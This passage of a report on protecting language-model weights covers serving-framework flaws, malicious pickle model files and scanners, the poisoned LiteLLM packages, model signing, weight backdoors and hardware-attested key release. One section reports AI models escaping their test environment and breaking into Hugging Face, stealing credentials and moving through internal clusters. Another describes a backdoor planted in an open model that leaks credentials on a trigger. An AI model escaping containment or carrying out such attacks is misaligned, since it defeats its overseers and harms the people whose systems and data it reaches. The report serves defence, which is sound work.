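Two weeks later CERT/CC published six more flaws, all unpatched at the time. One let attackers bypass the filter added in March. That filter used a denylist, which blocks functions known to be dangerous and lets everything else through, so an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the list omits. An allowlist, which admits only the few functions a message needs, is much harder to get around.

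Another of the six flaws let a stranger tell the server to broadcast its weights and then receive all of them, if the operator had set no access keys. The attacker didn't need to run code on the machine, because SGLang already had this function for distributing weights between accelerators. According to vuln.today's *Sglang*, which collects the project's vulnerability records, the flaw had a severity score of 7.5 and several of the code-execution flaws scored 9.8, but for a company with private weights, this flaw is about as bad as those.

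On 8 October a new record appeared for a flaw that remained even if operators had switched pickle off, as CERT/CC advised. A message in the new format could contain a pickle, which SGLang would then read. Outsiders could reach this code only in certain installations spread over several machines. CERT/CC's draft patch from March had a similar weakness because it tried msgpack first and fell back on pickle if that failed. Continuing to accept pickle lets old and new components work together during a changeover, but attackers can exploit it until the old format is removed.

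By 18 November, vuln.today listed 39 CVEs for SGLang. The site's summaries are second-hand, and many of the entries concern crashes rather than break-ins. But a company that used the affected features would have spent much of 2026 exposed to a published flaw with no patch, even if it installed every update promptly.

### Other causes, and how quickly attackers respond

LMDeploy, a serving framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can run models that answer questions about images. A customer can send an image's web address for the server to fetch. Before version 0.12.3, the server fetched any address, including those inside the operator's own network. This flaw, known as server-side request forgery, let outsiders use the server to reach machines that don't accept connections from the internet.

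On a cloud machine, an internal address provides temporary credentials. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) explains that serving machines often have broad permissions, including access to the storage that holds the model files. A thief could therefore use a picture request to reach the weights without running any code on the serving machine. One of SGLang's six July flaws, which came three months after the LMDeploy advisory, had the same cause.

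Shortly after the advisory appeared in GitHub's main database on 21 April 2026, Sysdig, another security company, set up a honeypot, an imitation target meant to attract attackers. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after publication. The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, asking for the cloud credentials, looking for databases, testing whether the server could contact the outside world, and trying a function that disconnects prefill machines from decode machines. Sysdig knew of no public exploit at the time and concluded that the advisory gave enough detail to build one.

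The 12-hour figure is an uncertain measure of how quickly attackers acted on the advisory. LMDeploy's maintainers had published it in their own repository on 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack, and the honeypot was not yet running then, so it could not have recorded an earlier attempt. Sysdig's suggestion that language models now help attackers turn advisories into exploits is plausible, but nothing in the recorded session proves it. A honeypot shows what attackers are interested in and able to do, but not whether they broke into any real customer's system.

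Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines, had a flaw with a different cause, CVE-2025-62593. Ray accepted jobs without a password. To stop hostile web pages from submitting jobs through a developer's browser, it rejected requests carrying the label that browsers normally use to identify themselves. Some browsers let a page change that label, so a developer who visited the wrong page could run an attacker's program without knowing it. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. CISA lists it as exploited, which is stronger evidence of attacks than a single honeypot provides, although CISA counts failed attempts as well as successful ones.

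LiteLLM is a gateway that forwards requests to models from many providers. Two of its flaws, CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-35029, were missing permission checks that let people with ordinary accounts use administrator functions. Passwords don't prevent this, because these users have valid logins. An intruder in LiteLLM would usually get no weights, since the models run elsewhere.

Attackers do not pursue every published flaw this eagerly. Orca knew of no attacks using the SGLang flaws it reported. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days, and vuln.today gives estimates below 1 percent for all the critical SGLang flaws it lists from July to October. These estimates are little help in judging the risk from a patient intelligence service that wants a particular company's weights.

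Even so, half a day is less time than many companies need to test and install an update, and for SGLang there was often no update to install. Until they can update, operators have to limit who can contact the serving machines and what those machines can contact. Sysdig's most worthwhile recommendation against flaws like LMDeploy's is to enforce the newer version of Amazon's credential service, which requires a token that a simple fetch can't obtain.

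### Looking for flaws systematically

Individual reports cover only the places researchers chose to look. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader search using a fuzzer, a program that generates many test inputs and watches for failures. Unlike most fuzzers, which send malformed data, this one, called GRIEF, sends valid requests and varies how they overlap. It shifts their timing, cancels some partway through, and joins parts of different sequences together, keeping the combinations that strain the server.

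The hard part is recognising a failure. As the fingerprinting experiments showed, rounding alone can change a model's answer. GRIEF therefore repeats a suspicious sequence at temperature zero and finds the first token that differs from the original answer. It then calculates

Δ = L(new token) − L(original token)

where L is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token in the repeat run. If the tokens had probabilities of 41 and 40 percent, Δ would be about 0.02, and rounding could easily have tipped the choice. At 90 and 1 percent it would be 4.5. GRIEF dismisses the difference if the original token is still among the top candidates and Δ is below a set threshold. Otherwise it treats the difference as a fault in the serving software.

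Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a model with half a billion parameters.

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts another's answer | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One request severely slows others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These add up to 13 findings, although the text of the study gives 15. Both agree on 10 confirmed bugs, and two have CVEs.

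In one test of a corruption bug, the model had to add up the baby clothes a woman had received. It correctly answered 87 when the request ran alone, but 63 in all ten trials alongside the attacker's request. The wrong answer was as fluent as the right one, and the server reported no error. When the researchers repeated affected runs with three unrelated attacker texts, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same, so the attacker could spoil an answer without controlling its content.

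In a test of slowdowns, eight simulated customers normally received their first token after a median of 12 milliseconds. A single attacker, never running more than one request at a time, slowed the service so much that only 16 customer requests received a first token in 47 minutes, with a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The crash in SGLang needed an unusual combination of ordinary requests, which GRIEF found in about two minutes.

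None of the reported cases gave the attacker access to the weights, and the tests used small models on the researchers' own machines, without the limits and monitoring of a commercial service. But the failures arise from shared caches and schedulers. Authentication and safer formats would not have prevented them, since every request was valid and could have come from a paying customer.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) instead studied flaws that others had already reported. They collected 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related software. Advisories label each flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of programming mistakes. The most common labels were code injection (24 times), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialization (22). Shifat and colleagues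 found no evidence of a kind of programming mistake specific to language-model software.

This finding is a little weaker than it sounds, because advisory writers must choose a label from the existing catalogue, and a new kind of mistake might well be filed under an old name. The keyword search also returned 35 advisories about packages unrelated to language models, and many of the rest concern applications and agents rather than serving frameworks.

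Shifat and colleagues partly addressed the labelling problem by reading 100 of the advisories and sorting them by risks typical of language-model applications. More than a third fitted several categories. In one recurring combination, an attacker's text influences the model's output, and the program makes the familiar mistake of running unchecked text, here the model's output, as part of a command.

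### Are research origins to blame?

SGLang's history fits the explanation well. Its code accepted messages from anyone who could reach a port, reviewers assumed the network was private, and people who reported flaws often got no answer. Sarathi-Serve, which really is a research framework, had no patch when Oligo published its findings.

But companies made the same mistakes. NVIDIA wrote TensorRT-LLM as a commercial product, and Oligo has no evidence that it copied the flaw from a university project. The problem also occurs outside AI. MongoDB, a database developed by a company, long accepted connections without a password by default. In early 2017, extortionists wiped tens of thousands of exposed databases. The advisory study also points towards ordinary programming mistakes, and GRIEF's findings relate more to the pursuit of speed than to trust between colleagues.

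Maintainers can also point out that they warned users. According to vLLM's documentation, traffic between machines running vLLM is insecure by default and should be kept on an isolated network. Ray's developers have long said that Ray is meant for strictly controlled networks. If an operator exposes an internal port anyway, the maintainers could fairly call that an installation mistake.

This defence is only partly convincing. Antiproof found that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide made the server listen on all network interfaces. People presumably chose that setting so that customers could reach the public interface, but it also exposed an internal port that read pickles. A private network also protects the weights only until someone gets into it. An intruder who got in with an employee's stolen password could send messages to the serving machines while posing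 as one of the company's own programs.

The evidence better supports the narrower explanation that programmers trusted messages between parts of their own system, and that this habit spread through copying and haste. This can happen at a university or a company, though a research project may have fewer people whose job is to stop it.

A fair test of whether research origins explain these flaws would compare young infrastructure projects of similar size and popularity, some from universities and some from companies, including databases and message brokers as well as AI software. The same auditors would spend equal time on each project, count the flaws caused by missing authentication or unsafe formats, and record how long repairs took. Popular software attracts more security researchers, so SGLang's 39 CVEs may partly reflect the attention it has received, and equal audit time would correct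 for this. If the company projects had as many of these flaws and took as long to fix them, research origins would explain little.

Neither study makes this comparison. Shifat and colleagues leave a comparison with other software to future work, and their data allow only a rough one. Of the 162 advisories on Python packages in their collection, 132 (81 percent) had a fix when they gathered the data. They also cite an earlier study by Alfadel and colleagues of 1,396 vulnerability reports on Python packages in general, in which more than half of the flaws had no fix when they became public. Language-model software looks better on these figures, but its maintainers may have had months after publication to produce a fix, while the earlier study counted fixes on the day of disclosure.

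## Model files, model hubs and the software supply chain

The flaws in serving frameworks mostly let outsiders attack a running server over the network. Companies also risk attack when their engineers download models, datasets and software packages made by other people. Even a developer that keeps its own weights private may download open models for comparison, and it depends on a lot of outside software. If one of these downloads contains a malicious program, that program runs inside the company's network with the permissions of whoever opened it.

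Most shared models come from model hubs, websites where anyone can publish a model for others to download. Hugging Face, the largest, hosts more than 2.5 million.

### Why opening a model can run a program

Many model files use pickle, the Python format that made several serving frameworks vulnerable through their open ports. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, saves its files in this format, which can store almost any Python object.

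Legitimate model files use pickle's ability to call functions to rebuild their arrays of weights, but a malicious file can use it to run operating-system commands before the user has given the model any input.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 to prevent model files from running code when they are loaded. A safetensors file contains the weights and a header that gives the name, size and position of each tensor. The format has no instruction for calling a function. GGUF, which followed in 2023, is also meant to hold only data, and it stores the model's settings in the same file as the weights so that programs can load it quickly.

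| Format and loader | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, ordinary loader | Nothing | The file can run any program |
| Pickle, PyTorch's "weights-only" loader | Calls to functions outside a short approved list | Attackers may find a way around the list; users switch the loader off when it refuses a model |
| Safetensors | Commands in the weights file | Malicious code or settings in accompanying files; altered weights |
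| GGUF | Commands among the weights | Flaws in the loader; malicious settings in the file itself; altered weights |

Pickle remains common. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that about 45 percent contained a pickle file in March 2025. Repositories with only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month. Those with both pickle and safetensors versions had another 1.7 billion, though many of those users probably loaded the safer safetensors file.

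PyTorch has used its weights-only loader by default since version 2.6, but the loader rejects some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15 percent) contained a model the loader would reject. The maintainers of Flair, a text-analysis library, turned off weights-only loading so that their models would load, and their users may not know they have lost this protection.

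Safetensors protects only the weights file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) points out that users still need the model's architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares its input, all of which can come from a stranger. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated an OpenAI model and included a password-stealing program. The repository had reached first place on the site's list of trending models.

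### Flaws in the programs that read safe files

Three flaws disclosed in 2026 show how a file without any pickle in it can still endanger the machine that loads it.

| Program and flaw | Affected versions | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama, CVE-2026-7482 | Before 0.17.1 | 0.17.1 |
| SGLang, CVE-2026-5760 | Before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the "kernels" package installed | 5.3.0 |

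Ollama is a popular program for running open models locally. A GGUF model file records the size of each grid of weights, but Ollama did not check that size against the amount of data in the file. If the recorded size was too large, Ollama read past the data into neighbouring memory and saved that memory's contents as part of a new model, which an outsider could then retrieve. The Hacker News reports that this memory could include access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The flaw has a severity score of 9.1. The fix checks the recorded size against the actual data before processing it.

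Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the advisory from the company that found the flaw, estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet. Outsiders could directly attack at most that many, since some had presumably installed the fix. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) dates the fix to 25 February, almost ten weeks before Cyera's advisory, but operators had little reason to hurry until the advisory appeared. Cyera also says that Ollama listens on all network interfaces by default, while The Hacker News says the Windows version accepts connections only from its own machine, so exposure evidently depends on the installation.

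The SGLang flaw involved chat templates, which specify how the software arranges the system prompt, questions and replies before the model processes them. Templates use a small programming language called Jinja, and SGLang ran them without a sandbox, a restricted environment that would have kept them away from the rest of the machine. A malicious template in a GGUF file could therefore run any Python code on the server. CERT/CC published the flaw on 20 April 2026 after the maintainers again failed to respond. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

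This flaw's score of 9.8 makes it look easier to exploit than it was. The operator had to choose the attacker's model, and the code ran only when someone used SGLang's reranking function, which sorts documents by relevance.

Transformers is Hugging Face's library for loading models. Users can set it not to run code that comes with a model, and Hugging Face recommends this setting. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution*, a malicious configuration file could make the library run an attacker's code anyway. The affected versions had an estimated 232 million downloads in six months. Probably far fewer machines were vulnerable, because build systems download the same package repeatedly and the flaw also required the kernels package.

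The programmers had treated a size, a template and a setting as harmless because they were only data. Programs that load models need to check all of these, and companies should assume that some don't. SC Media reports advice to treat loading a model like running code. That means opening an unfamiliar model on a machine with no credentials and no outside connection, so that a malicious file has little to steal.

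### The contest between scanners and attackers

Hubs scan uploaded models to catch malicious files before anyone loads them. Hugging Face uses several scanners, some made for pickles and others for general malware. Most rely on lists of known dangers, so they share the weakness of SGLang's denylist. In early 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in the supposedly safe format of Keras, another model-building library. Hugging Face then added one supplier's rules for detecting it, but Digregorio and colleagues report that other scanners on the site still missed examples weeks later.

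Kellas and colleagues instead restrict what each pickle file can do. Their program, PickleBall, analyzes the source code of the library used to make a model and determines which functions a benign model from that library needs. It blocks all other functions during loading, which made loading only about 2.6 percent slower.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built three new kinds of malicious pickle and tested them on ten scanners and four hubs. One kind went undetected in 63 percent of cases and also got past PyTorch's weights-only loader, which they believe no earlier attack had done. They designed these files to avoid detection, so the result doesn't measure how many of the malicious files already on hubs go unnoticed. Their proposed changes raised the weights-only loader's F1 score by 19 percent. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that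 are correct.

Digregorio and colleagues run the model and monitor the actions it performs through the operating system. Their program, RE-MOAT, has a list of expected actions for loading a model, answering requests and training. Benign models behave predictably in each phase, so an unexpected network connection or a newly started program is suspicious whatever the file format.

| Study | Test material | Attacks detected or blocked | False alarms |
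|---|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 252 harmless and 84 malicious models | All 84 | 51 harmless models refused (20 percent) |
| ShadowPickle | New attacks on ten scanners and four hubs | 37 percent for one kind of attack | Proposed changes cut one scanner's rate by 16 percent |
| RE-MOAT | 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks, 334 models from an earlier dataset | All | None observed |

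PickleBall's false alarms would be a serious problem on a hub. If one model in a thousand were malicious, PickleBall would refuse that model and about 202 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in 203 would involve a malicious model. Users who kept running into refusals would probably switch the protection off, as Flair's maintainers did.

RE-MOAT's results are the best of the three, but 31 attacks are a small sample. If they were independent examples of everything attackers might try, catching them all would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true miss rate of up to

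1 − 0.05^(1/31) ≈ 9 percent

The real uncertainty is larger, because 23 of the 31 come from eight published flaws. RE-MOAT has to run each model, which takes more computing than reading a file, and it can report only what the model does while it is being observed. It seems most useful for the files that matter most, after a scanner that needs less computing has removed the obvious attacks.

### The poisoned LiteLLM packages

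A company that scans every model could still install malware with the software around it. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) traced the dependencies of 3,859 applications on Hugging Face. The applications' programmers had listed 6,089 library versions, which required another 2,773 that they had not listed. Public databases contained 1,229 vulnerability records for these libraries.

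LiteLLM, the gateway whose permission flaws attackers later exploited, is one such dependency. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the index from which most Python programmers install packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and secrets in the machine's settings, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. As with the LMDeploy flaw, attackers could use stolen cloud credentials to reach a company's stored weights.

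The attackers had already compromised Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's automated release system used to check software for known flaws. They apparently used Trivy to steal LiteLLM's publishing credentials, then uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code remained clean, so reading it would not have revealed the malware. Akamai describes a chain of such thefts, in which the credentials from one project helped the attackers compromise the next. Three days after LiteLLM, they compromised the package of Telnyx, a communications company.

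Accounts differ on how long the poisoned versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, which allows a rough check:

1,700 × 40 = 68,000 installations in 40 minutes

1,700 × 152 = 258,400 installations in 2 hours and 32 minutes

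At the normal rate, the shorter period doesn't allow enough time for 119,000 downloads. Over the longer period, those downloads would be 46 percent of all installations, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of users automatically took the latest version. PyPI's figure is also more credible because PyPI runs the index. The number of organisations that lost credentials is harder to estimate, since one company's build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day.

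Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specified exact versions of its dependencies. PyPI recommends lock files, which also record a hash of each package, so that the installer rejects a changed file even if the version number is the same. It also suggests a "cooldown", a setting that ignores releases less than a few days old. A three-day cooldown would have protected LiteLLM users. But delaying every update gives attackers more time to exploit published flaws, and they sent their first requests to Sysdig's imitation LMDeploy server within half a day of an advisory. PyPI therefore advises letting security fixes through early.

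### What the Hugging Face breach showed

Hubs have to open strangers' files too. When OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026, they broke into Hugging Face with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's data-processing system contained two flaws that let a dataset run code. The models collected credentials from the first machine and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

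Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) includes a later finding that the intruders accessed only five customer datasets, which appeared to relate to the security challenges given to the models. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, replaced the affected credentials and advised its users to change their access tokens.

Many companies load files from the hub automatically, so an intruder who replaced a popular model could reach all of them through a single break-in. Hugging Face says it verified that its own software packages and container images were clean. For the public models, it says only that it found no evidence of tampering. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that such findings don't rule out the possibility that the intruders had the access needed to make changes. A company that downloaded a model that week would need its own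 way to check the file, ideally against something the publisher produced before the model reached the hub.

### Signing a model, step by step

A digital signature provides such a check. The publisher keeps a private key secret and shares a matching public key, which anyone can use to test the publisher's signatures.

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release. SHA-256, the usual choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing even one weight gives a different number. The publisher should include the configuration, templates and code, since the flaws described above show that these files can be as dangerous as a pickle.
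2. The publisher lists the file names and hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with its private key. For a model in 200 files, the 200 hashes take up only 6,400 bytes, so one small signature covers a terabyte of weights.
3. The publisher records the signature in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. If a thief uses the key and the log shows a signature that the publisher didn't make, the publisher can warn its users.
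4. Before loading the model, the recipient checks the manifest's signature with the public key, recomputes all the hashes and compares them with the list. If any file is missing, altered or extra, the loader should refuse the model.

The recipient has to get the public key from somewhere an attacker could not have replaced it. LiteLLM began signing its container images after the March attack. It recommends taking the key from one fixed point in the project's history, which nobody can change later without detection.

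Developers of closed models can use the same process internally. A signature made when training ends lets each serving machine confirm that it has the intended weights. Hashing a terabyte would take more than eight minutes on one processor core that handles 2 GB per second, but 16 cores working on separate files could finish in about half a minute.

A signature is useful only if the software checks it. Ollama's Windows version installed updates without checking their signatures, although the macOS version checked them. An attacker who could interfere with an update could therefore replace it with any program. The Hacker News reported in May 2026 that this flaw was still unpatched more than 90 days after researchers told the maintainers about it.

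Someone who steals a private signing key can produce valid signatures for malicious files. If LiteLLM's release system had signed packages automatically, the attackers might have gotten their malware signed too. PyPI recommends replacing long-lived publishing passwords with credentials that expire quickly, which gives a thief less time to use them. A remote customer cannot confirm that a server performed the final check, a problem that hardware attestation is meant to solve.

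### Backdoors that leave the file format intact

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on the risks of open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using signatures to confirm where a model came from before testing what it does. It also tells them to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

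The order makes sense because, according to the guidance, "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Someone may have altered a model to perform normally on every test the company thinks to run.

Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input activates, into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the altered model ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming tool, the trigger caused it to leak the project's credentials. The researchers wrote that almost nothing people run today would detect the attack.

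Converting such a model to safetensors would not remove the backdoor, because it is in the weights. A pickle scanner would find no command to flag. RE-MOAT isn't designed for this attack either, since Digregorio and colleagues exclude manipulation of a model's answers from its scope. Ordinary testing would reveal the backdoor only if a test happened to include the trigger. If the trigger were a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be 125 trillion possibilities.

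An attacker can also plant a backdoor by making only small changes to a model. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting one by altering the built-in memory from which some newer models retrieve learned information. In one experiment, this changed about 0.02 percent of the model's parameters.

A signature from Alibaba would let users detect an altered copy passed off as the original. But many models on hubs are openly modified versions of someone else's work. Ma and colleagues found that 42.8 percent of the models in their collection relied on other models. Someone who publishes a modified model containing a backdoor can sign it under their own name, and the signature will be valid. Users learn who is responsible for the file but still have to decide whether to trust that publisher.

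That decision is no easier with an original release. F5 Labs, the research group of a network security company, notes that most developers of the open-weight models it studied don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't rule out that a developer deliberately trained in a hidden behaviour. If one did, a valid signature would show only that the model, including its backdoor, hadn't been altered since the developer signed it.

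Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore recommend controls that continue after deployment, including access restrictions, output filters and human oversight. The Qwen demonstration supports restricting access, since the altered model could leak the project's credentials only because the programming tool had let it read them.

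## Encrypting weights in use and releasing keys only to verified machines

A developer can encrypt its weights on disk and in transit, but the accelerator needs a readable copy to compute with. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large language model. The practical alternative is to confine the readable copy to a part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read. The developer then releases the decryption key only after the hardware reports what software it is running.

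### What the hardware encrypts, and what the operator still sees

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer, and using TEEs is called confidential computing. On server processors, the two common kinds are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Each protects a whole virtual machine by encrypting everything the machine writes to main memory with a key that stays inside the processor. The host's operating system still starts and stops the virtual machine, but if it reads the machine's memory, it gets only encrypted data.

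Recent NVIDIA accelerators have a confidential mode that extends this protection beyond the processor. On the B200, the hardware and drivers encrypt the data and commands that pass between processor and accelerator, as well as the traffic between accelerators over NVLink, the fast connection inside a server (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

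Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the accelerator's own memory. Asad and Grunseid write that they do, which contradicts the account by Jain and colleagues given earlier. But Asad and Grunseid omit this memory from their own list of the boundaries that the hardware encrypts, so Jain and colleagues are probably right that the chip only controls which programs can read it. If so, someone who could probe the memory chips directly could read the weights. That would be difficult, because the memory sits in the same package as the accelerator, whereas a server's main memory is on removable modules.

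Even with a trusted execution environment (TEE), the machine's operator can see when requests arrive, how much data moves and how long each reply takes. The TEE also does not prevent timing leaks through shared caches. The operator can still switch the machine off, or copy the encrypted contents of main memory and watch how they change.

The hardware's encryption also does not extend beyond NVLink. Jain and colleagues point out that traffic between racks travels over ordinary networks without this encryption, and that one unprotected machine in a cluster is enough to expose the model. Asad and Grunseid add that confidential mode blocks direct transfers between an accelerator and the network. This makes it harder to run prefill and decode on separate machines, as many large services do.

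### Releasing a key, step by step

A developer needs a way to tell a real TEE from an ordinary machine impersonating one. This matters most when new replicas start automatically. According to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a new program in a normal Kubernetes cluster presents an identity to the key store, which relies on the cluster's control software to confirm it. Whoever controls that software can therefore obtain the keys. With attestation, the key store instead relies on a report signed by the chip.

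In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, published an open specification for this process called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own premises or in a national cloud. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the steps, as does *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique published by the Agentic AI Foundation.

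1. The developer encrypts the weights and writes a manifest that identifies them and lists the software allowed to open them. The developer and the custodian, which runs the key-release service, both sign it.
2. The customer starts the serving software in a TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads, called a measurement. Any change to the software gives a different measurement. The software also creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
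3. The software asks the custodian's key broker for the decryption key. The broker answers with a challenge, a random value that it will accept only once, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report that ties together the measurement, the challenge and the temporary public key. If the manifest requires it, the accelerator supplies a report as well.
5. The broker checks the signatures and follows the certificates back to the chip's manufacturer. It makes sure that nobody has revoked them, that the report answers the current challenge, and that the measurement is on the manifest's list. If anything fails to match, it sends no key.
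6. The broker encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key. Only the TEE that produced the report can open it, so a machine that passes on someone else's report gains nothing.

The software must then renew its permission at set intervals. If it doesn't, it is supposed to stop serving and erase the key. Siddique concedes that a line of Python recording the key as erased doesn't prove the key is gone from memory. Withdrawing permission also can't recover weights that someone has already copied out.

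OPAQUE's public tests cover much less than this process. The 91 test cases check the specification's logic against made-up certificates and include none of the accelerator's cryptographic checks. The demonstration runs the broker and workload in a single ordinary program with a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key to software with the approved measurement and refused it to a modified version. This shows that the comparison of measurements works, though that is one of the easier steps.

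OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, with an NVIDIA H100 and with separate AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. Two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files. This matters because outsiders can recompute a measurement only if the same source code always produces the same program. Both results come from OPAQUE, and Help Net Security advises builders to test the specific machine they plan to use.

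A correct measurement also doesn't show that the approved software is safe. Siddique gives the example of a serving program with an export function, which attestation doesn't remove. SGLang's function for broadcasting weights is a real case. A TEE running the flawed version without access keys would have passed every check above and then sent the model to a stranger. The pickle flaws would be just as damaging, since an attacker who runs code inside the TEE can read the same data as the serving software, and a measurement taken at launch doesn't change when someone breaks in later.

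### How much slower a protected model runs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without protection on a server with eight B200 accelerators.

| Model | Parameters | Accelerators | Serving software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 1 | Standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1 | SGLang modified for confidential mode | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
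| Nemotron-3-Super | 120 billion | 1 | Standard SGLang | 2–3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | 4 | Modified SGLang | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | 8 | Modified SGLang | About 3%, or 14% with short replies |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 8 | Modified SGLang | 11% with short prompts, 2% with long ones |

Standard SGLang normally copies each new token back to the processor while the accelerator computes the next one. In confidential mode, the accelerator had to wait for the copy to finish. The smallest model slowed down the most because of this wait, not because of its size. Nemotron's design already rules out the overlap, so it lost little speed from the wait. The modified version of SGLang restores the overlap by moving the copying to a separate worker.

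Commands from the processor add a second cost. Each one took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a test of a model with 9 billion parameters on vLLM, the server answered eight requests at once and so produced eight tokens per step:

8 tokens ÷ 1,772 tokens per second ≈ 4.5 milliseconds per step without protection

8 tokens ÷ 1,179 tokens per second ≈ 6.8 milliseconds per step with protection

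Asad and Grunseid put the number of commands per step at about 185. At 12.25 extra microseconds each, these would add 2.3 milliseconds, which is the whole difference. The delay stays the same however many customers share the step, so it matters less on a busy server. Bundling many commands into one reduces the delay.

When a model runs on several accelerators, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that software can't remove. Most of this overhead occurs while the model reads the prompt, so a long reply spreads it over more tokens. Using more accelerators than the model needs increases the overhead. MiniMax-M2.7 slowed down half as much on four accelerators as on eight and kept 94 percent of the speed.

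These small percentages are less exact than they look. Two runs of the same eight-accelerator test gave losses of 4.8 and 1.1 percent. The table's figure of about 3 percent is more reliable because it comes from repeated runs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells protected inference, but they publish the settings that perform badly too. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting a protected machine takes.

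Their transfer rates do allow an estimate of loading time. Protected transfers from processor to accelerator ran at between 3.5 and 10 GB per second, depending on the test, against about 52 GB per second without protection. For the 1 TB model described earlier, each of eight accelerators needs 125 GB:

125 GB ÷ 10 GB per second = 12.5 seconds

125 GB ÷ 3.5 GB per second ≈ 36 seconds

If all eight load at once, even the slower figure is well below the 80 seconds the machine needs to fetch the file over its network connection.

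Measurements on older accelerators vary more. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that an H100 lost 4 to 8 percent of its throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21 percent longer for Mistral-7B and 27 to 30 percent longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Throughput and delay are different quantities, and both depend heavily on how many requests run together. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same bottleneck between processor and accelerator on the newer H200, which was worst with short inputs and small batches. A company would have to measure its own workload, but on current hardware with adapted software, speed is no longer a strong reason to reject TEEs for ordinary chat.

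Jain and colleagues nevertheless say that most inference still runs without this protection. Cohere, a Canadian developer, added it to its Model Vault service in September 2026 at no extra charge. According to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026), the service combines NVIDIA accelerators with Intel or AMD TEEs, and neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read customers' data. Cohere says every reply comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens for each request or only when the machine starts.

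Cohere is selling customers privacy for their prompts. The same hardware should hide Cohere's weights from the cloud company, though customers have no particular reason to check that. Siddique describes OPAQUE's aim as the reverse of the usual one: it "protects the model from the customer." This is harder because the customer may own the machine.

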